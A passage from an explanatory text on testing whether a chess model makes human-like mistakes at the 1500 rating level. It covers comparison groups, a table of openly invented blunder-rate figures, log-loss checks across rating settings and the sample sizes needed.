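5. **The comparisons.** At a minimum, these are a second group of people from the same stratum, an ordinary engine, and an engine that makes random mistakes at the human rate.
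6. **The raw results.** Other researchers need the model's probabilities and sampled moves for every position, with confidence intervals that account for several moves coming from the same game or player.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers. The control is a strong engine that blunders at random on 8% of its moves.

| Measure | People rated 1500–1599 | Model | Control | Largest gap allowed |
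|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder rate, all positions | 8.0% | 8.2% | 8.0% | 0.5 points |
| Blunder rate, easier half | 2.0% | 2.3% | 8.0% | 0.5 points |
| Blunder rate, harder half | 14.0% | 14.1% | 8.0% | 1 point |
| Blunder rate, under 5% of time left | 12.0% | 11.6% | 8.0% | 1 point |
| Same wrong move when both err | 40% | 38% | 6% | 5 points |

The control matches people perfectly in the first row and fails the other four. The model passes a row only if its whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the allowed range. It has to pass all five rows, so adding rows makes passing by chance less likely.

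These measures could still look similar for players rated 1400 or 1600, so the study also has to test whether the model matches the right level. It should compute log loss on the same 1500-rated players' moves with the model set to 1300, 1500 and 1700. The 1500 setting should have the lowest log loss. Comparing settings on the same moves is better than comparing accuracy across groups of players, because stronger players are easier to predict.

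Testing against narrow margins takes a lot of data. If people and the model both blunder on 12% of hurried moves, it takes about 18,000 hurried positions to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under one percentage point. The clock study's test set had 47,562, but they came from players rated 1200 to 2500, so a single 100-point rating band would contain only a few thousand. Lichess has enough games to supply the rest. The last row is harder to fill, because the human figure requires positions that many players of the same rating have faced, and most of those come from openings and endgames.

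If the model fails some rows, the study should narrow its claim. For example, if it fails only the row for hurried moves, the study should limit its claim to say that the model errs like a 1500-rated player on unhurried moves.
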